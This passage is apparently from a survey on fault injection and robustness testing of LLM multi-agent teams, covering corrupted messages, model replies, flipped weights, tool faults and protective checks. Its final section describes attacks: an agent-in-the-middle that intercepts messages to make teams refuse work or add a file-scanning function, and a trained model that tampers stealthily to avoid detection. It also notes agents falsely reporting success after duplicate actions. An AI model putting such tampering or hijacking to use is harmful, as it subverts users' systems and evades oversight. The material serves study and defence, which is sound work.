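With the fault, Table-Critic still solved 6.32% of the tasks it had solved without it when using GPT-5, and 70.61% when using DeepSeek-V3. Based on the scores without the fault, that is 22 of 348 tasks for GPT-5 and 221 of 313 for DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model, which therefore solved about ten times as many.

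Jia and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 follows instructions more strictly, including the bad one, while DeepSeek-V3 often challenged suspicious reasoning despite its instructions. Huang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for GPT-4o's larger losses under AutoTransform. Jia and colleagues also report that GPT-5's judge accepted wrong reasoning in about 93.68% of the failed cases. That is exactly the share of tasks that the GPT-5 team failed (100 − 6.32), so the figure is probably not a separate count of the judge's decisions. A comparison with runs that corrupt only the reasoning would also help, because a GPT-5 judge that was free to check might still have missed some of the errors.

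The reversal does not occur with every team or fault. MetaGPT and Camel kept none of their tasks under Blind Trust. Under Hallucination, MetaGPT kept 45.34% with GPT-5 and 23.29% with DeepSeek-V3, apparently because GPT-5 was better at comparing a false statement with the original task. Under Role Ambiguity, teams again kept a larger share with DeepSeek-V3 than with GPT-5, both in Table-Critic (91.05% against 79.31%) and in Camel (69.88% against 61.05%). However, Camel kept 58 tasks with each model, and its GPT-5 percentage is lower only because GPT-5 had solved more tasks to begin with. A stronger model may therefore help a team notice mistakes but make it worse at ignoring orders.

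### How the teams recovered

The researchers also studied the logs to find out where recovery came from. Four of them sorted the agents' reactions into types, and GPT-5 then labelled the remaining logs. Its labels agreed closely with human ones (a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They traced the reactions to four sources:

- Mechanism: the structure of the team, such as a critic loop or an automatic retry.
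- Rule: conditions in the program, such as a filter for duplicate messages.
- Prompt: role descriptions and examples that keep an agent on its task.
- Reasoning: the model itself notices that something is wrong.

For each source, they calculated how often it reacted to the fault, how often the reaction repaired the immediate error, and how often the task then succeeded. With faulty tool requests, mechanisms reacted in at least 85% of tasks and always repaired the request, but as few as about 61% of tasks succeeded. Delayed damage may explain some of the remaining failures, and ordinary variation between runs may explain others, since each task ran only once.

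The first of these rates is meant to show how often a team detects a problem, but it is hard to interpret for other faults. For Role Ambiguity and Blind Trust, it is 100% at the prompt level simply because the tester has changed the prompt. By this count, MetaGPT reacted to Blind Trust in every task, but it solved none of them. The rate is also 100% at the reasoning level for Hallucination, but the researchers' list of reactions includes accepting the false information completely.

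### Faults in the model provider's reply

Many agents use HTTP to call a language model that runs on another company's computers. AgentChaos, a tool from 2026, injects faults into the model's replies. According to its project page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, AgentChaos intercepts replies in the software that handles HTTP traffic, so testers don't have to change the agent's code. It records both the model's original reply and the altered version, and marks whether it applied a fault to each call.

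There are six types of fault.

| Fault | What the agent receives | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A server error | An overloaded service or a rate limit |
| Timeout | A timeout | A congested network or slow server |
| Empty | A reply with no content | A safety filter that blocks the answer |
| Truncate | A reply cut off at 30% of its length | A token limit or broken connection |
| Corrupt | Garbled characters | An encoding error |
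| Schema | JSON or HTML in place of the expected format | A faulty proxy or a changed interface |

Each of the six types can affect either the text of a reply or a request to use a tool. It can occur once, in every call, in each call with a probability of 30%, or in the first three calls. That gives 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 configurations. Eight compound faults and nine that test particular positions in a run bring the total to 65.

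Suppose the model answers the worker with "Two rooms are free on 12 May. The Garden Room has 30 seats, and the Long Room has 50." Truncation might leave only "Two rooms are free on 12 May." The worker's program stores this shortened text in the worker's memory as its finished answer and sends it to the verifier.

An injected error may behave differently from a real one, depending on how it reaches the agent. In a sample log on the AgentChaos package page, a server error reaches the agent as the text "[API ERROR] HTTP 500: Internal Server Error." Software that calls a model usually retries automatically when it receives an error status, but that retry may never start if the agent gets only the text.

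### Losses by system and model

The project page reports results for five systems, four of them teams, on four models. MapCoder is a pipeline of planner, coder and debugger. MAD is a debate, AutoGen is a conversation between a coder and an executor, and EvoMAC revises its work over several rounds. The table shows how many percentage points each team lost on HumanEval, averaged over the fault configurations. MetaGPT attempted the same set of programming problems in MAS-FIRE.

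| Model | MapCoder | EvoMAC | AutoGen | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.61 | 18.48 | 19.44 | 24.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.32 | 23.53 | 21.42 | 18.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.48 | 19.87 | 15.38 | 17.73 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.76 | 20.55 | 20.00 | 19.11 |

The page reports the same ranking across all four models and concludes that architecture, rather than model capability, determines robustness. Its table only partly supports this. MapCoder is always the worst by a wide margin, but EvoMAC lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with each of the other models. With any one model, the three teams other than MapCoder are within six points of each other, so their order may not mean much.

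The ranking of systems by points lost also changes between tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, AutoGen lost more than EvoMAC on HumanEval but about half as much on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions (7.05 points for AutoGen and 13.63 for EvoMAC). MapCoder again lost the most on all six sets of tasks. Because these losses are in points, a team with a high clean score can lose more, and calculating retained success would require the clean scores.

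The fifth system, Mini-SE, is a single agent with tools. It lost only 0.87 points on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the page's claim that every system shows a significant drop. Mini-SE may handle faults well, or it may have solved few of these harder tasks even without faults.

Timing made a large difference. Faults in every call lowered MapCoder's score by up to 62.39 points, and compound faults lowered it by up to 86.36. According to the package page, a single early fault can lower a pipeline's score by up to 83.87 points. One early fault should not do more damage than the same fault in every call, so these maximums probably cover different sets of faults. An early fault is still dangerous in a pipeline because the coder and debugger both build on what the planner wrote.

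### Harmful faults that look like ordinary answers

Truncation did the most damage. The project page explains that agents notice server errors and timeouts and try again, but an empty or shortened reply can pass for a valid one. The package page describes corrupted and wrongly formatted replies as the most dangerous in practice because they look valid. Its results don't support this for corrupted text, the only type of content fault that lowered scores by less than 7 points. Garbled characters are easy to notice, but a reply that stops after a complete sentence may look finished.

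AgentChaos also tested whether existing methods could diagnose failed runs. They identified the type of fault with less than 53% accuracy and the faulty step with less than 56%. Rule-based methods reached about 52%, and language models at most about 47%. Accuracy for truncation was 4.3%. Random guessing among six types would get about 17% right, so the methods were consistently mistaking truncation for something else. According to the project page, developers blame the model's ability, which is understandable because a poor model can also give incomplete answers.

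### Two flipped bits in the model

A fault can also be in the model itself. A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its output, and a memory error can change one of them. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) picked one weight at random for each faulty run and flipped two of its bits. They flipped two because the memory of modern graphics processors can correct a single flipped bit. Every model call in the run used the altered weight.

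The experiments ran 218 tasks many times each, for 6,814 runs in total, and more than 4,300 of those runs had a fault. The tasks came from three benchmarks. HomeBench has an agent control devices in a home, AgentDojo tests whether instructions hidden in an agent's data can hijack it, and Agentic Misalignment tests whether an agent takes harmful actions in difficult situations. Most of the results are for Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights.

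The average damage was small. On HomeBench, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, but the model wrote 51.3% more text. Across the three benchmarks, nearly all the extra text came from "token storms", in which the model repeats a single word or fragment until it reaches its limit. No agent on AgentDojo recovered from a token storm, because the benchmark ends a run when the model produces no valid action.

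Agents recovered from some malformed tool calls by noticing that an action had not taken effect, or by checking the call against the tool's specification, and then trying again. The recovery rates were 24.4% for Qwen3.6-27B, 25.9% for Qwen3.8-27B and 3.3% for Granite 4.1-30B. The rate of malformed calls was 61.4% for Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 11.0% and 2.3% for the other two models. The paper's table doesn't give the rate without flipped bits, so some of these malformed calls may be unrelated to the flips.

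Under a few faults, the agent still wrote fluently but made mistakes, such as misreading a number or updating a payment without good reason. On average, the hijacking attacks in AgentDojo succeeded about as often with faults as without. But when Rubey and colleagues took one fault that had let an attack through and repeated it across the benchmark, the attacks' success rate rose from 31.0% to 43.0%, while the agent's success rate at its own tasks stayed about the same (56% and 58%). They chose this fault for its effect, so the result shows that a fault can help attacks succeed, not that faults usually do.

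All of these runs used single agents. They show what a damaged model might send to other agents, such as a long string of repeated words or a valid request with the wrong amount, but not whether those agents would detect the error. The recovery rates don't carry over to teams either, because the agents corrected themselves using feedback from their tools rather than from other agents. The effect on a team would also depend on its setup. For example, if the worker and the verifier run on the same copy of the model, one damaged weight affects both the work and the check on it.

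### Faults in tool results

A third injection point is the result that a tool returns to a healthy agent. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five single-agent configurations on 120 such faults. On average, the agents passed between 8.6 and 10 of the 10 scenarios for each type of visible fault (timeouts, errors, refused permissions and changed formats), but only 4.2 to 5.2 when the result was outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty and came with no error message. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) based its mix of faults on problems reported in public software projects. Under these faults, average task scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and a model with 120 billion weights kept no larger share of its score than one with 20 billion. If an agent books a room and the confirmation is lost, it may not realise that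 the booking succeeded and may book the room again. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested lost or late responses and found repeated actions in 66 of 100 trials with a simpler setup. It found none when the software around the agent kept a lasting record of the agent's actions and the target could recognise repeats.

### What the tester controls

The deeper the injection point, the less control a tester has over the error that the rest of the team eventually sees.

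| Injection point | Under the tester's control | Left to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Finished output | Which message is wrong, and how much of it | Whether the recipient notices |
| Instructions | The wording of the bad instruction | Whether the agent obeys, and what errors it makes |
| Tool result | Which result is wrong, and in what way | Whether the agent uses the tool and believes the result |
| Model response | Which reply is damaged, and in what way | What the agent makes of the damaged reply |
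| Model weights | Which bits change | Whether the output changes at all, and how |

If a fault rewrites an agent's output, a small loss in performance suggests that the team noticed the error or did not need the altered text. A small loss is ambiguous if the fault changes the agent's instructions, as AutoTransform does.

Testers who inject faults at random also leave the number of faults to chance. If each model call fails with a probability of 30%, as in one of the AgentChaos settings, then for a run with n calls:

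chance of at least one fault = 1 − 0.7ⁿ

This is about 66% for a run with three calls and 97% for a run with ten, so a team that makes more calls gets a harder test at the same setting. The same applies to tools, as *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out for tasks with more steps. In Gupta's experiments, two agent designs with the same fault setting encountered 47 and 52 faults. Of the 450 runs that Iannillo and colleagues scheduled for faults, 55 received none, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Excluding those runs increases the drop in task scores from 60% to 67%.

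To reduce this uncertainty, Mazumder and Lia record a clean run, then replay its tool results with exactly one changed. Xu also replays the model's responses, which removes variation in the agent's behaviour but prevents the agent from responding in a new way. For multi-agent teams, the tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can target faults by agent and by phase of the work. For example, a tester can delay the planner's model calls but not the worker's.

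The same fault can look different to two agents because their software presents errors differently. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave single agents temporary tool errors that they should have handled by repeating the call. When the error appeared only in the tool's message, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. In a separate test, the researchers restated the error in a new user message with advice on what to do. This raised small models' success rate on visible errors by 14.2 points on one benchmark but made no measurable difference on another.

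## Lost, late, duplicated and altered messages

A team can also fail when every agent works properly but a message between agents disappears, arrives late or changes in transit. Zhou and colleagues studied these faults in more than 29,000 runs and found that the damage depends heavily on whether the team can get the affected information some other way.

### The interceptor

Zhou and colleagues place an interceptor between the sender and the receiver. It acts after the sender has written a message and before the receiver reads it. They describe its effect as a mapping:

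(m, S) → (m′, S′)

Here m is the original message and S is the relevant workflow state, such as the queue of messages awaiting delivery. After the fault, they become m′ and S′. A message includes its text and details such as its sender, recipient, task, session, version and time, so a tester can also inject a fault without changing the text, for example by attaching a report to the wrong task.

Some faults change only the message, as when "50 seats" in the worker's report becomes "30 seats". Others change only the state, as when the report stays in the queue until the verifier has stopped waiting for it.

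The interceptor doesn't change how the models reason or how the tools work. Messages in clean runs also pass through it unchanged, so its presence can't explain a difference between clean and faulty runs. After each run, the researchers compare the original message with the one that arrived, if any, to confirm that the fault took effect.

### Six message faults

The table illustrates six faults using the meeting-room team. In most examples, the worker is reporting to the verifier that the Long Room is free on 12 May, has 50 seats and costs €550.

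| Fault | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-delivery | The message never arrives | The verifier receives no report |
| Deadline timeout | The message misses its deadline | The report arrives after the verifier has stopped waiting |
| Stale replay | An outdated message arrives as if it were current | The verifier receives a report from an earlier search, for 5 May |
| Partial content | Part of the content is missing, but the rest is readable | The report gives the room and the price but not the seats or the date |
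| Semantic corruption | The message is readable but its meaning has changed | The report gives the Long Room's 50 seats to the Garden Room |
| Duplication | The message arrives more than once | The verifier's approval reaches the decider twice, and the decider books two rooms |

Jia and colleagues tested only repeated and misdirected messages, so most of these faults are new. Zhou and colleagues used the first five faults in their main experiment and duplication only in smaller experiments.

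Under their timeout, a message either meets the deadline or misses it. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) instead varied the length of the delay between two agents playing a prisoner's dilemma game. As the delay grew, mutual cooperation first fell and then rose, so the effect of one deadline does not reliably predict the effect of shorter or longer delays.

### From network trouble to faulty messages

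Network faults do not always reach the agents. Zhou and colleagues injected faults into the lower layers of the network in 3,600 runs and recorded what the agents received. They recorded no symptom in 36.0% of the runs. A fixed delay produced a late message in 58.3% of the runs that used it and a timeout in the other 41.7%. Timeouts also followed lost packets, broken connections and several other faults, so an agent cannot tell what caused a timeout.

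In these runs, corrupted packets never led an agent to accept a corrupted message, and duplicated packets did not directly produce duplicated messages, probably because network protocols discard damaged and repeated packets. Duplicated messages came from software that resent requests.

A change in a message's meaning is therefore more likely to come from the software that handles messages, or from the agents themselves. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes how handoffs between agents can weaken a fixed restriction without any network fault. For example, an agent that summarises its work for the next one may turn an order to stop into a caveat.

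### Requests, observations and evidence handoffs

The researchers number the stages at which they inject faults. I2 covers action requests, including both the planner's instruction and the worker's search request to the database. I3 covers observations, such as the database's answer, and I4 covers evidence handoffs, such as the worker's report to the verifier.

If the planner's instruction is lost at I2, nobody has looked for a room yet, but if the report is lost at I4, the worker has already found the Long Room and only the message about it is missing.

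### The teams and the runs

The 100 tasks came from five domains. Three are sets of tasks on the simulated websites of WebArena: an online shop (Shopping), administration pages (Admin) and a discussion forum (Reddit). The fourth, SWE-bench, has agents fix problems in software projects, and the fifth, TheAgentCompany, consists of office tasks. The teams ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B, and had one of three topologies:

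- Sequential: a planner, a worker, a verifier and a decider form a chain, like the meeting-room team.
- Hierarchical: a supervisor gives the task to a worker, receives the evidence, checks it and decides.
- Flat: the team has the same chain as the sequential one, plus a direct branch from the worker to the decider.

Two of these names meant something different in the earlier experiments with AutoTransform and AutoInject. There, a flat team had no leader, and the agent at the top of a hierarchical team could choose among several versions of an answer. The supervisor here has one worker and receives one version.

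The main experiment had seven conditions: a clean run, non-delivery at I2, and each of the first five faults in the table at I4. Each combination of task, model and topology ran three times:

7 conditions × 100 tasks × 3 models × 3 topologies × 3 repetitions = 18,900 runs

The researchers scheduled a fault for 16,200 of these runs. It took effect in 15,882, and they left the other 318 out of their analysis. They used another 5,400 runs with faults at I3 to compare the three stages. The remaining runs were for the network experiment and tests of protective measures.

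### Four failures in five

Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect, 80.2% failed. The flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential teams in 3.3% and the hierarchical teams in 3.2%.

The overall rate is close to the plain average of the three topologies:

(47.0% + 96.7% + 96.8%) / 3 ≈ 80.2%

The overall rate therefore depends on which teams the researchers chose. Two of the three topologies have only one route for the evidence, and the rate would have been lower with more teams like the flat one.

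The type of fault made much less difference, with failure rates ranging from 73.4% for timeouts to 85.5% for partial content. Some of the failed tasks might have failed without a fault too, but excluding them changes little. Among tasks that succeeded without a fault, the failure rate once a fault was injected (the clean-conditional loss) was between 96.5% and 97.2% for the sequential and hierarchical teams, and between 36.8% and 61.6% for the flat teams, depending on the model.

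In 89.4% of the runs, the researchers could link the fault to a later change in the team's work, such as a failed delegation or a forgotten condition. The team still succeeded in about one in ten of those runs (1,457).

### Failures without a warning

About a fifth of the failures with complete detection records were silent, and partial content caused 69.6% of the silent failures. The table shows what share of each fault's failures were silent.

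| Fault | Silent failures |
|---|---|
| Partial content at I4 | 76.2% |
| Semantic corruption at I4 | 26.3% |
| Stale replay at I4 | 10.0% |
| Non-delivery at I2 | 2.3% |
| Non-delivery at I4 | 0% |
| Deadline timeout at I4 | 0% |

The flat topology prevented many failures but hardly any silent ones. In a matched set of runs with complete records, 94.6% of sequential runs failed, compared with 32.1% of flat runs. Silent failures occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat runs. More than half of the failures in flat runs were therefore silent, so the failures that remain after switching to a flat topology will be harder to find.

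### When the team can get the information again

The results for the Admin tasks show how much the stage matters. The table gives retained success after non-delivery.

| Topology | Model | I2 | I3 | I4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Sequential | Qwen3.8-27B | 56.2% | 35.4% | 0% |
| Sequential | Qwen3.5-9B | 72.4% | 75.9% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
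| Hierarchical | Qwen3.8-27B | 55.1% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | Qwen3.5-9B | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0% |
| Flat | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |
| Flat | Qwen3.8-27B | 55.1% | 34.7% | 100% |
| Flat | Qwen3.5-9B | 75.0% | 78.6% | 96.4% |

In these tasks, the worker repeatedly requests a web page and reads it. If one page fails to arrive at I3, the worker may see the same information on a later page. Zhou and colleagues checked this in 110 runs of the sequential and hierarchical teams on DeepSeek. In 82 runs, a data table reached the worker after the fault, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed.

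By I4 the loop has ended. None of the 110 matched runs with a fault at I4 included another tool call, so the sequential and hierarchical teams could not replace the missing report. The flat teams received it through their extra branch.

Teams had fewer chances to recover in the other domains. On Reddit, SWE-bench and TheAgentCompany, no run in the matched comparison succeeded after non-delivery at I2 or I3, and the researchers found no later step in which the team obtained the information again. At I4, the flat teams did well on Reddit (92.7% to 100%) and SWE-bench (78.9% to 100%). Their results varied more on TheAgentCompany (42.9% to 100%) and were poor on Shopping (0% to 53.3%).

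The zeros at I4 depend on a workflow in which no agent asks for the missing report. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents that could ask. In each of the 1,000 tasks in its benchmark, UnCoBench, a main agent must gather facts from several colleagues, decide which of three candidates, if any, qualifies, and calculate a figure. One colleague may overlook the first request, leave out a detail or answer about the wrong context, such as April instead of March. The fault is in the colleague's reply rather than its delivery, but the main agent faces much the same problem as when a message is lost.

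When a request was overlooked, 11 of the 13 models lost between 0.2 and 3.3 points. Qwen3.8-27B lost 1.4 points, although it kept none of its Admin tasks when a sequential team lost the evidence handoff. The only large loss was Muse-Glimmer-30B's, at 47.2 points. With incomplete replies, 11 models lost between 1.0 and 30.0 points, while the other two did slightly better than with reliable colleagues. With replies about the wrong context, every model lost at least 6.0 points, and one lost 78.8.

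This order fits the pattern of silent failures in Zhou's experiment. An agent can easily tell that a reply is missing, but it has to read closely to notice that a figure is for the wrong month. With reliable colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 96.7%. When one colleague answered about the wrong context, their scores fell to 45.8% and 90.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol followed up on the bad reply in 46.6% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 90.8%.

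The choice of model mattered much less in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Across 1,408 matched cases, changing the model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of the failed runs, while switching to the flat topology rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%. The results of UnCoBench suggest that the small effect of changing the model may be specific to workflows in which agents have little opportunity to recover, for example because they cannot request a report that never arrived.

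A loss is also harmless if the receiver didn't need the message. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, had agents skip a helper's message when they were confident of their own answer. In four settings where the messages improved accuracy, the agents skipped 59% to 80% of them and kept an estimated 76% to 95% of the improvement. Accidental losses would do more harm, because they aren't limited to messages that an agent can spare.

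### The flat team's untouched copy

The flat teams' advantage comes largely from how the experiment works. In a flat team, the worker's evidence reaches the decider by two routes, one through the verifier and one direct. The direct route carries a copy made before the interception, so a fault at I4 damages only the copy sent through the verifier.

When the evidence handoff failed to arrive, flat teams had a success rate 66.5 percentage points higher than sequential teams. Switching from the sequential to the flat topology turned 584 failed runs into successes and caused no new failures. When the fault occurred at I2 or I3, before the worker's evidence splits into two copies, the topologies' success rates differed by less than one point.

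The size of the advantage therefore depends on where the tester puts the faults. In the main experiment, five of the six faults were at I4, and the flat teams led the sequential ones by about 50 points. The comparison of stages also included semantic corruption, for which the flat teams led by 42.3 points at I4 and by almost nothing at I3. A plain average over its five conditions, three of which come before the split, gives a much smaller lead:

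(66.5 + 42.3 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 ≈ 22 points

Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra path rather than to flatness as such. The experiment tested only how much a second route helps when the fault can't reach it, and a sequential team with the same direct branch would count as flat by this definition. A reader who sees only the abstract's 53.0% and 3.3% could easily conclude that flat teams are robust in general.

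The intact copy also helped less against a false report than against a missing one. When the report is false, the decider must choose between two versions instead of using the only one it has.

In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of conflict in pairs of agents. The second agent had its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or a database's structure, and received an answer from the first. Across five models and five sets of tasks, the second agent could answer 2,667 questions correctly from the evidence alone. After seeing the first agent's message, it answered 297 of them (11.1%) incorrectly. For the worst combination of model and task, the figure was 32%.

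Most of those changes followed a wrong message. In 77 of the 82 cases checked, the second agent had adopted the other agent's specific wrong answer. The risk from a wrong message is higher than 11.1%, because the message was right for many of the 2,667 questions. Instructing the agent to prioritize the evidence did not reduce the problem. An intact copy of the evidence therefore doesn't guarantee a correct decision.

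### Right answers that count as failures

The second design choice is what counts as success. For tasks that depend on evidence, Zhou and colleagues may require that the answer is correct, that the expected evidence arrived, and that this evidence supports the result.

They give an example from Reddit in which a fault removes three required pieces of evidence from the worker's message. The verifier accepts the incomplete message when it should reject it, and the team goes on to give the correct answer. The researchers record this as a silent failure. The same would happen in the meeting-room team if the number of seats dropped out of the worker's report and the verifier approved the Long Room anyway. The office would get a suitable room, but the verifier would have approved it without evidence that it had enough seats.

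The stricter rule makes sense because a team that approves rooms without checking the seats will sooner or later book one that is too small, and a score based only on the answer would hide the problem until then. But the rule also raises the failure rate, especially for partial content, the fault that removes evidence. The 85.5% failure rate and the 76.2% silent share for partial content therefore include some runs that would have satisfied a user. The researchers don't report how many, so the figures can't be converted into rates of wrong answers.

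The rule may also explain some large differences between domains. The table gives failure rates for flat teams.

| Domain | Semantic corruption | Partial content |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Reddit | 66.7% | 97.7% |
| TheAgentCompany | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| SWE-bench | 3.1% | 100.0% |

On SWE-bench, flat teams failed every time the report arrived incomplete, yet they kept at least 78.9% of their tasks when it didn't arrive at all. This difference is odd because the decider had the intact copy in both cases. The incomplete report may have misled the team, or accepting incomplete evidence may have counted as a failure even when the software fix was right. Zhou and colleagues note that the Reddit, SWE-bench and TheAgentCompany workflows require explicit evidence for the final decision, which supports the second explanation.

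In Shopping, the rule can work differently because the team may already have completed the action on the website when a later fault alters the evidence for it. The order is then correct, but the team's account of it is wrong. For someone who runs a shop, this is a different problem from a wrong order, and a study could distinguish the two by reporting both the outcome and the state of the evidence.

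### Sending again and checking the evidence

Zhou and colleagues also tested two kinds of protection in 1,098 runs. Execution-side protection resends missing messages and ignores duplicates. Evidence protection checks whether a message contains the facts the task requires, and obtains them again if any are missing or inconsistent. In the meeting-room team, execution-side protection would resend a lost instruction to the worker, while evidence protection would look the room up in the database again if a report lacked the number of seats.

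The table shows success rates without protection and with protection suited to each fault. Identity corruption, a form of semantic corruption, attaches evidence to the wrong thing.

| Fault | Suitable protection | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-delivery | Execution-side | 0% | 100% |
| Duplication | Execution-side | 0% | 100% |
| Partial content | Evidence | 55.6% | 100% |
| Identity corruption | Evidence | 50.0% | 100% |

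Of 106 runs that failed without protection, execution-side protection rescued 67.9% and evidence protection rescued the other 32.1%, with no overlap. Stale replay caused no failures in these tasks, although it often did in the main experiment, so the perfect scores are specific to a small and probably easier set of tasks. In a separate test on Reddit, evidence protection raised success from 44.4% to 77.8% under partial content and from 33.3% to 77.8% under semantic corruption. The teams also succeeded 77.8% of the time without faults, so the protection fully restored their success rate.

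Resending a message can cause an action to be repeated, because the sender may not know whether the first message arrived. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this with tool calls that had lasting effects, such as charging a customer. Leading models that were instructed to act exactly once checked before trying again. They repeated the action in 0.5% of runs when it had succeeded and only the confirmation was missing. When the first request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and they repeated the action in 56% of runs.

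An idempotency key is an identifier that the sender attaches to a request and reuses when it retries, so that the recipient can recognise the repeat and ignore it. When Li made keys available for every action, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents rarely noticed their own duplicates and reported success in 90% of the runs that contained one.

According to *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), an agent may redo a finished operation even though the handoff correctly records it as complete. A filter for duplicate messages cannot prevent this, because the message arrived only once.

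Evidence checks can also improve a team's work without changing its score. In one test of partial content and identity corruption, flat teams without protection succeeded in every run, but an agent accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of the runs. Evidence protection eliminated these mistakes, and the success rate stayed at 100%. Because runs with these mistakes still counted as successes, the test's success rule seems to have been more lenient than the one under which the Reddit example failed.

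The checks add few web requests if the team obtains evidence again only when something is wrong. This saved two requests in each clean run compared with always looking the evidence up a second time, or 15.4% of the sequential teams' requests and 13.3% of the flat teams'. However, the checks only work if someone knows in advance which facts a message should contain. A false alarm also does more harm if the team discards a suspicious message without replacing it. When Gong and colleagues removed correct messages, accuracy fell by 20.7 to 25.4 points.

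### When every path is corrupted

Evidence protection works only if the team can still reach information the fault has not affected. Zhou and colleagues tested this by extending the corruption in steps, with 18 runs for each combination. The table shows the number of successful runs with no protection and with both kinds of protection combined.

| What the fault corrupts | Sequential, without | Sequential, with | Flat, without | Flat, with |
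|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first handoff | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| The first handoff and its replacements | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Every evidence path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the fault corrupts only the first report, a sequential team can reject it and get a correct one. If the fault also corrupts every replacement, the team still recognises the bad evidence but never receives a correct report. The flat team still succeeds through its direct branch. If the fault reaches that branch too, the flat team fails in all 18 runs, the same as the sequential team.

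Sending extra copies of a message has a similar limit. In *AgentComm-Bench*, Bansal and Gangwani (2026) sent every message twice between simple scripted agents that did not use language models. If the network loses each copy independently with probability p, the chance of losing both is p². At a loss rate of 80%, both copies are lost 64% of the time, and the agents reached 21.9% of their destinations instead of 10.0%. But a second copy helps against corruption only if it comes from a source or route that the fault has not affected. Accidental faults may well leave such a route intact, whereas an attacker can try to compromise it.

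## Deliberate attacks on agents and on messages

Random fault injection picks faults regardless of how much harm they will do and averages the results over many runs. An adversarial test searches for the fault that does the most harm, so its success rate does not estimate average damage.

Suppose a false seat count for the Garden Room gets past the verifier 10% of the time. A single accidental error in the database then causes a wrong booking in one case out of ten. An owner who wants the booking can try ten differently worded entries. If each has an independent 10% chance:

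chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The team is equally careful in both cases. An owner who can practise on a copy of the team may need only one try on the real team. A search can also miss the worst fault, so even a high success rate may understate what a better attacker could do.

### Agent-in-the-Middle

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle. An adversarial agent outside the team intercepts the messages sent to one victim agent and gives the victim instructions of its own. It uses the next messages it intercepts to judge how well those instructions worked, then revises them. The attacker knows the team's task but not its topology or models, and cannot alter any other agent, link, tool or database.

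The researchers tested two attack goals on teams running on GPT-4o. The first was denial of service, in which the team refuses to do its task. The second was a specific change to the team's output, which was an extra function that scans the names of the user's files in programming tasks and a letter four places further along the alphabet in multiple-choice questions.

| Goal | Success rate |
|---|---|
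| Refusal, all tasks | 64–99% |
| Extra function in a program | 73–99% |
| Shifted answer letter | 41–93% |

He and colleagues suggest that the extra function succeeds more often because it does not interfere with the code that solves the problem, so the other agents accept it more easily. The program may then still pass all its tests, so an attack can succeed in 95% of runs while the team's retained success stays close to 100%.

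The success rate also depends on the attacker's choices. In one team of three agents that could all talk to each other, the attacker tried to shift the answers to biology questions. The attack succeeded 43.9% of the time when the victim was the second agent to speak and 95.3% when it was the third. With the second agent as the victim and the attacker's access and goal unchanged, the success rate was 13.6%, 30.3% or 43.9%, depending on how persuasive the attacker's instructions were.

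The difference between the average and the worst case is especially clear in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. On a set of programming problems, the attack succeeded 52.7% of the time against the chief technology officer and 60.1% against the programmer, but never against the chief executive or the chief product officer. A tester who picked one of these four agents at random would expect a success rate of 28.2%, but an attacker who knew the team would pick the programmer. The researchers attribute the zeros to ChatDev's fixed goals and outputs for each phase. MetaGPT has no such protection, and the attack succeeded at least 75.7% of the time against every agent.

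The study did not include an attack on an agent's instructions or memory, so its high success rates show that messages are vulnerable, but not whether they are more vulnerable than the agents.

### Training an attacker to tamper

Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, trained a model to tamper with messages between agents. Their framework, Multi-round Adaptive Stealthy Tampering (MAST), shares its acronym with a well-known taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. They assume that the attacker controls some of the links between agents and can monitor the team for a long time, but cannot alter the agents directly.

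The attacking model chooses a goal that suits the team's task and works towards it in small steps. In each round it decides which agent to mislead, or leaves the messages alone to avoid detection. Each altered message must stay close to the original in meaning and style. To train the model, the researchers had it try alternative steps on a simulated team, estimated each step's effect on the team, and taught it to prefer the more effective ones.

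| Tasks | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative coding and research | 31.9% | 90.2% |
| Programming problems | 34.7% | 74.6% |
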